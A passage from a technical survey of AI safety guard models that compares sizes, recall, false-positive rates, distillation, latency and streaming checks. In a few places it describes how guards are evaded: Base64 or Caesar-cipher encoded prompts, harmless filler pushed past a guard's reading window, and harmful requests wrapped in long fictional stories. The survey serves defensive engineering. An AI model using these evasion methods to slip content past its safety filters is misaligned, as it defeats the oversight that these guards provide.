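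*HaloGuard 1.0* reports recall for both model sizes, but two of its tables contradict each other. In one, moving to the larger model raises recall from 90.5% to 92.2% and the false positive rate from 4.3% to 4.7%. In the other, recall stays flat (90.5% and 90.4%) while the false positive rate falls from 4.3% to 3.5%. The abstract agrees with the second set of figures, saying that the extra capacity improves precision instead of recall. The results by language also fit the second set, since the larger model raises fewer false alarms and misses slightly more in all five groups of languages other than English.

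Label errors make such small differences hard to measure. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 apparent failures and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of them overall and in 77% of the apparent misses. One prompt labeled harmful asked for a joke about men. After these corrections, the miss rates of the two models fall to 3.1% and 3.4%. However, the developers judged the labels by their own policy, and another reviewer might accept fewer corrections.

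An operator can still turn a larger guard's lower false positive rate into higher recall by lowering its threshold until it raises as many false alarms as the smaller guard. Recall at a matched false positive rate would show how large the gain is, but none of these developers reports it for each model size.

The widest gaps between model sizes come from *TRACE*. It has four reasoning models respond to 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, and labels each prompt, reasoning trace and answer by majority vote of three other models. PolyGuard's larger model beats its smaller one by 7.6 F1 points on prompts, 16.7 on reasoning traces and 15.5 on final answers. The larger model has 90.4% recall on prompts at a 9.1% false positive rate, but TRACE reports only F1 for the smaller one.

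The gap is only 3.3 points on PolyGuardPrompts, the test set released with PolyGuard, so the smaller model may do well mainly on material that resembles its training data. The gap also varies by model family. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard scores 88.2 on TRACE's prompts with 0.6 billion parameters and 88.3 with 8 billion, but the larger model leads by 7.7 points on reasoning traces.

UniGuard shows the smallest effect of size. Its average over the three tests rises from 68.7 at 0.6 billion parameters to 69.2 at 8 billion. Pham and colleagues call the gains from size marginal. The extra training, on 1,000 safety cases rewritten as prompts, answers, conversations and agent logs, raised the smallest model's average by 45 points.

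### Guards from different makers

Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and ties OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B at an average F1 of 84.9% on text. The larger guard scores higher on unfamiliar rules, at 94.1% to 91.3%. This second test, described in *Shieldstral*, has 90 yes/no questions based on categories that Mistral designed separately from those used in training. Each question comes with texts that break the rule and texts that break only a neighbouring one. For example, a guard asked about physical violence has to flag a text about violence and pass one about kidnapping.

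Mistral's researchers offer three reasons for the larger guard's lead: a policy prompt for each category, reasoning that breaks an unfamiliar rule into familiar parts, and more parameters. The test can't separate their effects. The larger model has seven times as many parameters in total, but it uses only a fraction of them for each token.

The scoring rule can decide whether a small guard model outscores a larger one. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the better of each model's strict and loose scores on every benchmark. By that rule, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 88.1 on English prompts, ahead of the 7-billion-parameter versions of WildGuard (85.8) and PolyGuard (87.0). With strict mode on every benchmark, it averages 84.7 and falls behind both. A fixed mode is the more realistic test, because an operator has to choose one before the traffic arrives. Mistral uses a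 third method, averaging the scores from Qwen3Guard's two modes.

Which maker's model scores higher also depends on the material. In the tests by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B scores 0.6 to 2.1 points below the smallest Qwen3Guard on prompts and answers, in English and in five other languages. On the reasoning traces in *TRACE*, it scores 79.6 and the same Qwen3Guard model scores 71.8.

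### Why a small guard can come close

A guard only has to choose between two or three labels, which is the argument for using small encoders such as GLiGuard. The choice is easy for plainly harmful requests, as the smallest Qwen3Guard's recall on HarmBench shows.

The training data matters at least as much as the parameter count. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* argues that a small model can beat much larger ones if its data is right. Its best evidence is an experiment that kept the model at 3 billion parameters and changed only the training. The researchers first used public safety data, then added safe texts that a language model had rewritten to break one rule but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text went into the training set twice, once with a question about each rule.

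The table shows the results on a validation set. The false positive rates follow from the formula in the previous section. The model without safety training never flagged anything and was right on 37.8% of the items, so the other 62.2% were violations.

| Training | Recall | Precision | False positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Public data | 46.0% | 90.8% | about 8% |
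| Public and generated data | 95.0% | 75.9% | about 50% |
| Merged model | 85.7% | 92.0% | about 12% |

The generated data doubled recall, but the model then flagged about half of the texts that broke only the neighbouring rule. Mistral fixed most of this by merging the weights of three models: this model, the one trained only on public data, and a general-purpose model of the same size. The merged model has nearly twice the recall of the one trained only on public data, at a similar false positive rate. None of the size comparisons above shows a gain in recall close to that. But the same language models wrote both the training texts and the validation items, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is.

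For each harmful subcategory, HaloGuard's developers also generated harmless prompts on the same topic and with the same vocabulary, so that the model had to learn to recognize intent instead of alarming words. The Qwen Team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" for the same reason.

Distillation can also make up for small size. A large teacher model labels the training data, and a small student model learns to reproduce the labels. The developer then pays to run the large model once, during training, instead of on every request. Qwen3Guard's first labels came from a vote among models with up to 235 billion parameters. The Qwen Team then used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to correct errors in those labels, which raised the 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, about as much as doubling the guard's size would on English prompts.

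### A distillation recipe

A full account of the procedure comes from da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They wanted guards small enough to run on an ordinary processor without a GPU, and worked as follows:

1. They compared several guards and chose the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as teacher. It was the best at naming the kind of harm and flagged the fewest harmless prompts.
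2. They collected about 97,000 prompts from 19 public datasets and removed any that also appeared in their test set.
3. The teacher labelled each prompt as safe or as one of seven kinds of harm. In a compressed form that fitted on a GPU with 8 GB of memory, it handled 3.4 prompts a second and finished in about eight hours.
4. They corrected two known weaknesses. The teacher often overlooked personal information, so they added that label to 1,711 prompts written to contain it. It also marked some prompts from two collections of harmful requests as safe. For these they consulted a smaller guard and then the dataset's own label, and dropped the 90 prompts that neither could resolve.
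5. They trained students with between 4 million and 0.5 billion parameters. For models meant for commercial use, they kept only the 75,022 prompts whose licences allowed it. About 68% of the whole collection was safe, and self-harm had only about 1,300 examples, so they gave rare categories more weight. The weight was the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a maximum of 12.
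6. They tested teacher and students on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, with labels that did not come from the teacher and a threshold of 0.5 for every model.

| Model | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The Qwen2.5 student is a sixteenth of the teacher's size, and its recall is 2.8 points lower. Its false positive rate is also slightly lower, but with only 600 harmless prompts that difference is within sampling error. DistilBERT has higher recall than the teacher but flags twice as many harmless prompts, so its recall may only be higher because it flags more readily. Both students are somewhat worse than the teacher at identifying the type of harm. On the balanced part of the test, their average F1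 over the seven categories is 0.50, compared with the teacher's 0.56.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues then removed parts of the recipe one at a time, using a student with about 4 million parameters. Without the extra weight for rare categories, its recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. No other change had a clear effect. Even with the full recipe, this student missed about half of the harmful prompts and flagged 17% of the harmless ones, so below some size distillation no longer compensates for having fewer parameters. The teacher also limits the result, because it missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts itself and a student that copies its labels will learn many of the same mistakes.

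### Where size still pays

Developers often recommend the larger guard for ambiguous prompts, but the published comparisons support this mainly for reducing false alarms. Manohararajah and Thangarasa trained two guards, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, whose F1 scores on English prompts differ by only 0.9 points. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the smaller guard flags 20.0% and the larger one 9.8%. Qwen3Guard with 4 billion parameters has a lower false alarm rate than the 0.6 billion version on PHTest (23.8% versus 29.2%), but a higher one on OR-Bench's thousand hardest harmless prompts (82.2% versus 72.7%).

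None of the family comparisons reports recall on ambiguous prompts that are truly unsafe. The nearest evidence is Karne's test of indirectly worded requests, in which the largest guard did best. However, the four guards came from four different makers, so size may not explain the result.

There is better evidence for disguised prompts. One of the ten attack strategies in *TRACE* hides the request in a code such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. The table gives F1 on these items for each model family, from the smallest model to the largest.

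| Family | Billions of parameters | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4, 8 | 2.4, 24.8, 43.5 | 0, 0, 3.7 | 18.2, 5.6, 5.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6, 8 | 46.0, 48.4 | 5.5, 38.9 | 11.1, 35.2 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5, 8 | 2.3, 4.6 | 38.2, 15.3 | 42.3, 29.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1, 8 | 37.1, 55.0 | 44.6, 1.9 | 33.1, 2.9 |

Larger models do better on the encoded prompts in all four families, and in Qwen3Guard the gain is very large. On the traces and answers that follow such prompts, the smaller PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 models score higher than the larger ones. F1 doesn't show whether the smaller models detect the harm or just flag more of everything. No guard here is reliable against this attack at any size, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which scores 15.2 on the prompts. If the code is known, decoding the text before it reaches the guard would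 probably help more than using a larger guard.

Size seems to help a guard apply unfamiliar policies when it has had no suitable training. The original Qwen3Guard scores 56.7 on DynaBench with 0.6 billion parameters and 70.4 with 4 billion. After further training by Pham and colleagues, both sizes score about 75. On PolicyGuardBench, the original models score 4.3 and 8.0, so neither is useful there without further training. Adding training examples with written policies raised the score of Pham and colleagues' smallest model from 64.8 to 70.3 on this benchmark, whereas moving to 8 billion parameters added one point.

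General-purpose models show the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 81.8 on PolicyGuardBench, far above every size of UniGuard. But PolicyGuard-4B, a 4-billion-parameter guard made for this task, scores 87.6. Its range is narrow, however, and it scores only 7.1 on ATBench's agent logs. An operator whose policies change often has more reason to pay for a larger model than one with a single stable policy and the data to train a guard for it.

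The results for less-resourced languages conflict. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, Qwen3Guard's average rises with size from 74.8 to 81.6 to 85.0. In strict mode, the gain from the smallest to the largest model is 1.9 points in English, 12.7 in Arabic and an average of 11.7 over 30 languages that the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not list separately. On PolyGuard's multilingual answers, however, the average rises from 74.2 to 78.1 at 4 billion parameters, then slips to 77.6 for the largest model. The choice of mode matters even more than size. On RTP-LX, the largest model averages 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode over the same 30 languages.

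HaloGuard's weakest languages remain weak in the larger model.

| Language group | Recall, 0.8 billion | Recall, 4 billion | False positive rate, 0.8 billion | False positive rate, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European and Hebrew | 99.0% | 98.7% | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Indic | 94.2% | 90.7% | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 91.3% | 88.0% | 62.7% | 52.6% |

A guard that flags more than half of safe prompts is unusable in those languages, however high its recall. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to limited training data, because harmful examples make up about 30% of the material in these two groups, compared with 45% in English. The developers also trained on seven African languages but list no results for them by size.

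It is unclear whether larger guard models do better on long inputs, because none of these comparisons tests the same content at different lengths. Reasoning traces are often long, and on those in *TRACE* the largest Qwen3Guard scores 3.9 points higher than the smallest. But on the Qwen Team's own set of reasoning traces and answers, the three sizes score 83.6, 84.0 and 84.0 in strict mode. UniGuard's three sizes also score nearly the same on ATBench's long agent logs.

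A guard of any size can read a long input in pieces. HaloGuard's developers divide the text into overlapping windows and flag the whole input if the guard flags any window. This stops an attacker from using harmless filler to push a request past the point where the guard stops reading. With windows of 4,096 tokens, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes, and each pass is another chance of a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 4.3% of safe windows and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 - (1 - 0.043)^4, or 16%, of safe inputs of this length. At 3.5% per window, the figure is 13%. The true rates are probably lower because overlapping windows share text, but a larger guard's advantage in false alarms can grow with input length.

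## What sets the delay a guard adds

A larger guard usually takes longer to reach a verdict, but the user's wait also depends on the format of the verdict, the length of the text and when the guard runs. Any of these can matter more than parameter count.

### Prefill and decoding

A language model works in two phases. During prefill it processes its whole input in parallel. For a guard, that input is the policy, the user's prompt and any answer to judge. During decoding it writes its output one token at a time, and every token requires another pass through the model. The delay of a guard that writes its verdict is therefore roughly:

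guard delay = P + n × t

P is the prefill time, n is the number of tokens in the verdict, and t is the time to generate one token. The prefill pass produces the first token, so a one-token verdict takes hardly more time than P.

Both P and t grow with the size of the guard. In prefill, the GPU does arithmetic on every input token, so P also grows with the length of the text. In decoding, the GPU does little arithmetic but has to read all the model's weights from memory for each token. The output format the developer chooses sets n, regardless of the guard's size.

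### A large guard that is faster than smaller ones

Zaratiana and colleagues timed four guards on one A100 GPU, one text at a time. Their own encoder, GLiGuard, generates no tokens, while ShieldGemma generates one, "Yes" or "No". Qwen3Guard generates a short structured verdict of about 12 tokens, according to *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the delay in milliseconds for three lengths of text.

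| Guard | Parameters | Tokens written | 64-token text | 256-token text | 1,024-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 0 | 26 | 32 | 73 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 1 | 85 | 138 | 314 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | about 12 | 421 | 428 | 454 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | about 12 | 426 | 428 | 486 |

ShieldGemma has more than three times as many parameters as the larger Qwen3Guard, yet it classified the shortest text five times as fast. Qwen3Guard's delay hardly changed with text length, which means that most of it was decoding. ShieldGemma's delay is nearly all prefill, so it rose almost fourfold as the text got longer. Each extra input token added about 0.24 ms to ShieldGemma's delay and about 0.06 ms to the larger Qwen3Guard's. If those rates held for longer texts, ShieldGemma would become the slower of the two at around 2,000 tokens.

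The test probably overstates the delay from a few extra tokens. The two Qwen3Guard models took almost the same time although one is twice the size of the other, which suggests that fixed software overhead at each step added more delay than the weights did. Their times work out to about 35 ms per token. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.5 ms per step for an 8-billion-parameter guard on a newer H100 GPU. At that speed, 12 tokens would take a little over 100 ms, and ShieldGemma's lead would be much smaller.

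With less overhead, delay visibly increases with guard size, though still less than proportionally. Liu and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3Guard in batches of eight texts and report 33 ms per text for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 54 ms for the 4-billion one and 64 ms for the 8-billion one. The largest has 13 times the parameters of the smallest and takes about twice as long.

GLiGuard is fast, and on average it is only slightly less accurate than the larger Qwen3Guard. Its F1 is 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on answers, against 88.7 and 84.1 for Qwen3Guard. It is much weaker on XSTest's answers, where it scores 74.3 and Qwen3Guard scores 92.1. Zaratiana and colleagues also found that GLiGuard misses harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories.

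An encoder scores all its labels at once, so it can use extra labels to catch more harmful content without the delay of generating more tokens. When GLiGuard also flags any prompt that it assigns to a category of harm, its F1 on HarmBench rises from 95.8 to 99.0. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which has more borderline prompts, the same rule adds false alarms and lowers F1 from 73.0 to 69.0.

### Reasoning before the verdict

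A developer who wants a more accurate guard can have it write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, instead of making it larger. This raises n, the number of tokens the guard generates, from a handful to several hundred.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested the effect at NVIDIA by training versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same set of examples. They trained one version to give labels directly. They trained another on explanations of about 300 tokens on average, which a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written for the same examples. For a third, they cut each explanation to one sentence of about 15 tokens. They also trained a dual-mode guard on half its examples with reasoning and half without. A marker in the prompt switches it between the two modes.

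The table gives average F1 on standard safety tests and on two tests whose custom policies may contradict the rules in the training data.

| Guard | Safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 84.6 | 86.8 |

On the standard tests, reasoning adds about one point, and one sentence of reasoning works as well as 15. The dual-mode guard does slightly better with its reasoning switched off, so the benefit there seems to come from training on explanations, which adds no delay at run time. On custom policies, full reasoning gains 3.3 points, nearly all of it on CoSA, a test in which a game studio might allow slurs or a law firm might allow graphic descriptions. F1 on CoSA is 81.8 with labels only, 83.7 with one sentence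 and 88.2 with full reasoning. Reasoning, like a larger model, is therefore worth using mainly when policies change often.

The guard without reasoning took an average of 19 ms per item. Unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to this, and reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%. These percentages describe GPU time better than they describe a user's wait, because Sreedhar and colleagues ran eight A100 GPUs with software that processes many items together. The extra 32 ms for unrestricted reasoning would mean about 0.1 ms per token, which is faster than any 8-billion-parameter model writes for a single request.

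In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner on a single H100. GuardReasoner explains its decision before giving it, and this version took 4,408 ms to write about 289 tokens, or about 15 ms per token. At that rate, a 15-token sentence adds about a quarter of a second, and 300 tokens about four and a half seconds.

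### Reasoning without writing

Latent reasoning is meant to keep the benefit of those extra steps without generating the text. At each step, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it normally uses to pick the next token. In a latent step, the model doesn't pick a token and instead uses the hidden state as its next input. A few of these steps replace a written explanation.

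Sai and colleagues first trained their guard, CoLaGuard, to write explanations, then replaced the written steps one by one with latent ones until only six latent steps remained. At 8 billion parameters, CoLaGuard took 342 ms per query against GuardReasoner's 4,408 ms, a 12.9-fold speedup. Its F1, averaged over prompts and answers, was 83.78, compared with 83.77 for GuardReasoner. Llama Guard 3, which is the same size and gives its label directly, took 111 ms and scored 75.55.

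The delay formula fits these measurements well. All three guards use versions of the same Llama model, so P and t should be similar. Llama Guard 3 wrote 3.67 tokens and GuardReasoner wrote 289.4. Fitting the formula to their delays gives a prefill time, P, of about 55 ms and a time per token, t, of about 15 ms. CoLaGuard wrote 12.9 tokens after its six latent steps. If a latent step takes as long as a written token, the formula predicts a delay of 55 + 18.9 × 15 = 339 ms, close to the measured 342 ms. By this estimate, the six latent steps account for about 90 ms of CoLaGuard's delay, and the label text for about twice as much.

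The latent steps' contribution to accuracy is less clear than the headline comparison suggests. When Sai and colleagues ran the trained CoLaGuard without latent steps, it still scored 80.92, keeping about two thirds of its lead over Llama Guard 3. That part of the lead probably comes from the training data.

Liu and colleagues built a similar guard, REALGUARD, that varies the number of latent steps it takes. After each step it computes the probability that its reasoning is finished, and it classifies the text once this exceeds 0.7 or after six steps. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 1.6 steps. It takes 57 ms per text, compared with 792 ms for GuardReasoner, and has a mean F1 of 84.9, compared with 84.0. If a reviewer wants an explanation for a flag, a separate 1-billion-parameter model writes one in a further 245 ms.

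These times are much shorter than the ones Sai and colleagues reported for the same GuardReasoner because Liu and colleagues processed eight texts together. GuardReasoner's 792 ms works out to 2.8 ms per token, which is too fast for a model of this size processing one text, so the figures are probably batch times divided by eight. A user whose text is in the batch has to wait for the whole batch to finish. The ratio between the two guards' times, about 14 to 1, is more informative than either time.

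Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter guard from the same starting point to give labels directly. It scored 83.0, about two points below the latent version in a matched run, so the latent steps do seem to help here. It took 68 ms, longer than REALGUARD, although it does slightly less computation. This suggests that differences of about 10 ms in these measurements mean little.

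| Guard, 8 billion parameters | Time per text | Recall, prompts | Recall, answers | F1, prompts | F1, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 ms | 63.4% | 53.6% | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 64 ms | 94.9% | 83.0% | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| GuardReasoner | 792 ms | 89.6% | 79.9% | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| REALGUARD | 57 ms | 88.3% | 83.0% | 82.8 | 81.6 |

Qwen3Guard does no reasoning, yet in strict mode it has the highest recall on prompts and ties with REALGUARD on answers, at a similar delay. Its lower F1 on prompts means it also raises more false alarms. On a set of 3,095 prompts written to deceive a guard, the 8-billion-parameter version of REALGUARD scores 92.6 and GuardReasoner 93.6. At 1 billion parameters, REALGUARD trails by nearly three points.

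### Before, alongside or after the generator

The same guard can add very different waits depending on where it runs. Let D be the guard's delay, F the time until the generator's first token, and G the time until its answer is complete. A product without a guard can show its first text after F.

| Guard's place | First text appears after | Added wait |
|---|---|---|
| Input guard, before the generator | D + F | D |
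| Input guard, alongside the generator | the larger of D and F | max(0, D - F) |
| Output guard, after the full answer | G + D | (G - F) + D |

An input guard that runs alongside the generator adds no wait if it finishes before the first token is ready. If the guard flags a prompt that the generator has already begun to answer, the computation used on that answer is wasted. The software must also hold back the text and any agent actions until the guard returns its verdict.

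An output guard that needs the whole answer removes the benefit of showing text as the generator produces it. Suppose the first token takes 200 ms and each of the next 159 takes 10 ms, so the answer is complete after 1,790 ms. The next table shows the added wait for a fast guard and a slow one.

| Guard's place | Fast guard (60 ms) | Slow guard (400 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 ms | 400 ms |
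| Alongside | 0 ms | 200 ms |
| After | 1,650 ms | 1,990 ms |

Switching to the slow guard makes the added wait almost seven times as long for an input guard that runs first, but only about a fifth longer for an output guard, because most of that wait is for the generator to finish. A larger guard or a short explanation is therefore easier to justify when checking complete answers than when checking prompts first. If the product never shows partial answers, for instance because another program reads the output, the output guard adds only D.

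### Keeping up with the generator

A streaming guard checks the answer at each token without writing out a verdict. A small added layer turns the guard's hidden state at that token into a probability that the answer is unsafe, and the software stops the answer when that probability is high enough. The guard keeps its earlier computations in memory, so each check processes only the new token.

What matters then is whether the guard finishes a check before the generator finishes its next token. Kavumba and colleagues express this as a ratio, where r is the time for one check and g is the generator's time per token:

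ρ = r / g

If ρ is below 1, the verdict on one token arrives before the next one is ready. If ρ is higher, the user sees some extra tokens before the software can react, approximately:

extra tokens shown = ρ rounded up to a whole number, minus 1

A slow guard does not necessarily fall further behind as the answer gets longer. The generator has already produced the waiting tokens, so the guard can read several of them in one pass, as in prefill.

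The researchers measured streaming guards of several sizes on H100 GPUs, against a Llama 3 generator with 8 billion parameters (9.8 ms per token) and one with 70 billion (99.2 ms per token, on two GPUs). The table also gives the share of 813 unsafe answers that each guard never flagged, and its false positive rate on harmless answers from XSTest.

| Guard's base model | Parameters | Time per check | Share of 8B generator's time | Share of 70B generator's time | Missed | False positives |
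|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.3 billion | 2.4 ms | 24% | 2% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 4.3 ms | 44% | 4% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 3.2 ms | 33% | 3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 6.0 ms | 62% | 6% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 9.5 ms | 97% | 10% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Reading one new token takes a model about as long as writing one, because the GPU has to load all the weights in either case. An 8-billion-parameter guard therefore only just keeps pace with an 8-billion-parameter generator, but it is idle nine tenths of the time when paired with the 70-billion-parameter one. A builder can add a larger guard to a larger generator without slowing the stream. Parameter count is not an exact guide to speed. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 guard is slower than the 1-billion-parameter Llama guard, probably because it has more layers, which must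 run one after another.

The ratios are averages from separate runs. At 97%, the guard has only 0.3 ms to spare per token, so an ordinary fluctuation could let an extra token through. Running both models on the same GPU would eliminate that margin. Even a fast guard can't retract the token that revealed the harm, because the user has already seen it. These guards also stop an answer only after two unsafe scores in a row.

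In this test, larger guards did not miss noticeably fewer unsafe answers. The differences were less than a point, well within sampling error for 813 answers. Larger guards did raise fewer false alarms, as in several of the family comparisons.

Streaming has tended to lower accuracy somewhat, because the guard must judge unfinished text. Over six sets of answers, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 83.6 when it reads complete answers, and its streaming version averages 80.4. Kavumba and colleagues' guard of the same size reaches 81.9. The streaming guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* reaches 83.6 on the same six sets with only 0.8 billion parameters. It scores 83.3 on the halves of the data that its developers did not use to choose its stopping rule.

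An early version of HaloGuard was tested on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Nearly every harmful answer in its training data was harmful from the first word, so the guard had learned to judge the prompt and ignore the answer. A second round of training raised its F1 above the earlier 72.8. This round used 106,043 answers, about half of them safe and many of the harmful ones turning harmful only partway through.

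The final guard stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70, so it can react to a harmful answer only one or two tokens long.

*HaloGuard 2.0* reports a time of 0.37 ms per token per stream when one H100 checks 64 answers at once. Kavumba and colleagues' smallest guard needs 2.4 ms for a single check, so 0.37 ms is almost certainly the time for one shared pass divided by 64. The full pass would then take about 24 ms, which is fast enough for a generator that writes up to about 40 tokens a second. With the 8-billion-parameter generator above, ρ would be about 2.4, and two extra tokens would reach the user.

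### Checking sentence by sentence

A builder can also have the guard check an answer at the end of each sentence. This takes far fewer checks than checking every token, and the guard always judges a complete sentence. Unlike with single-token checks, the user never sees the text that triggers a block, because the software holds each sentence back until the guard passes it.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the delay for a 4-billion-parameter guard by replaying recorded answers at different speeds. The average answer has 160 tokens, split into 16 sentences or parts of sentences of about 10 tokens each. One check takes 36 ms.

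If the generator waits for each of the 16 checks, they add 16 × 36 = 576 ms. If it writes the next sentence while the guard checks the previous one, the total added delay is 36 ms. At 160 tokens a second, a sentence takes 62.5 ms to write, so each check finishes before the next sentence is ready, and only the final check adds delay. A single check of the complete answer would also add 36 ms, but the user would see nothing until that check finished.

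For K sentences that each take c to write and D to check, the added delay with overlapping checks is:

added delay = D + (K - 1) × max(0, D - c)

The second term is zero as long as the guard checks a sentence faster than the generator writes one. With 10-token sentences and a 36 ms check, that holds for generator speeds up to about 278 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, a sentence takes 31.25 ms to write and the formula gives an added delay of 107 ms, close to the 102.5 ms that Yu and colleagues report. With a larger guard that needed 100 ms per check, the second term would be zero only up to 100 tokens a second.

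These figures measure when the answer ends. The user also waits longer for it to begin, because the first sentence has to be finished and checked before anything appears. That takes more than half a second at 20 tokens a second and about a tenth of a second at 160.

On average across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point. On StreamSafe, the researchers' own test set, versions built on base models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters all caught about 90% of unsafe answers within two sentences.

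Training on unfinished answers mattered much more, raising the share caught within two sentences on WildGuardTest from 61% to 89%. Guards meant for complete answers can do badly on partial ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of StreamSafe's safe answers at one or more sentences, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe the same way as their training data, so it favours their guard. But repeated checks also add false alarms, as they do when a guard reads a long input in windows.

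Stopping an unsafe answer early also reduces the number of tokens the generator produces. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard reached its decision after less than 5% of an unsafe answer and saved 451 tokens on average. In a product where 1% of answers are unsafe, the saving averages fewer than five tokens across all answers.

### Judging a prompt by its likely answer

A builder can have one or more small models draft quick replies to a prompt for the input guard to read alongside the prompt. The guard blocks the prompt if the drafts are harmful. A harmful request that looks innocent may be easier to recognise once a model has tried to fulfil it.

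The added delay is the drafting time plus the guard's own:

draft-and-judge delay = m × t_draft + D

Here m is the length of a draft in tokens and t_draft is the small model's time per token. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model writes a token in 3.2 ms, the same time a guard of that size needs to read one. A 50-token draft then takes 160 ms, and a 60 ms guard brings the total to 220 ms. Several drafts can run in parallel with little extra delay. A 70-billion-parameter generator that needs 99 ms per token would write about two or three tokens in the time the whole procedure takes.

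Kavumba and colleagues avoid even this delay by generating the drafts during training instead of at run time. They gave the opening of an answer to four models, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and each model wrote four continuations. Qwen3Guard scored all 16 completed answers, and the new guard learned to predict the average score. For the opening "To build a bomb, first you must", most continuations are harmful, so the guard learns to give it a high score before any harmful instruction has appeared. At run time, the guard runs only its usual check, which takes 9.5 ms or less.

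The method worked better than the Qwen Team's, which trains a streaming guard to find the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. At 8 billion parameters, Kavumba and colleagues' guard missed 4.9% of unsafe answers and the Qwen Team's missed 7.9%, with almost the same false positive rate on XSTest (4.5% and 4.6%). Kavumba and colleagues' guard stopped 92.6% of unsafe answers by the end of the first unsafe sentence, compared with 89.9% for the Qwen Team's.

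The choice of drafting model affects the result, as this comparison of 8-billion-parameter guards shows.

| Source of the drafts | Stopped in time | Missed | False positives on XSTest | Average F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 7 to 72 billion parameters | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, alone | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, alone | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 80.4 |

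One small drafting model can thus supply nearly all the benefit, but a badly chosen one loses much of it. Kavumba and colleagues warn against using models that refuse too often, because their harmless refusals make a dangerous opening look safe. When they used the most harmful draft instead of the average, the guard missed only 3.8% of unsafe answers, but false positives rose to 6.8%.

These gains concern answers that have already begun. On prompts alone, F1 stayed between 88.0 and 88.2 whichever models wrote the drafts.

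Drafting at run time is also weak because a small model may not answer as the real generator would. It may refuse a jailbreak that works on the generator, or fail to decode a coded request that the generator can decode. The same prompt can also produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one another time, as in HaloGuard's matched pairs, and only a guard that reads the actual answer can tell them apart.

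## What a guard costs in GPU memory and compute

The operator of a guard model pays for memory to hold its weights, memory for the text it processes, computation on every token, and capacity that sits idle outside peak hours. A larger guard raises all of these costs, but not in proportion to its size. Whether the increase matters depends on the size of the generator.

### Memory for weights and text

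To run at full speed, a model needs all its weights in GPU memory:

weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A 4-billion-parameter guard takes up 8 GB at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Using fewer bits saves memory. OpenAI's smaller safeguard model has 21 billion parameters and would need 42 GB at 16 bits. It fits on a GPU with 16 GB, as TechInformed reports from the model card, because OpenAI stores most of the weights in about 4 bits each.

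Measured memory use is somewhat more than the weights alone take up. *PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes carmaker Changan's guard for AI agents. After each tool result, the guard processes the task history and decides whether the agent may continue. In simulated attacks on an agent, it cut the attackers' success rate from 20.8% to 0.4%. The table shows versions built on three base models, running on an A800 GPU one request at a time. A GiB is about 1.07 GB.

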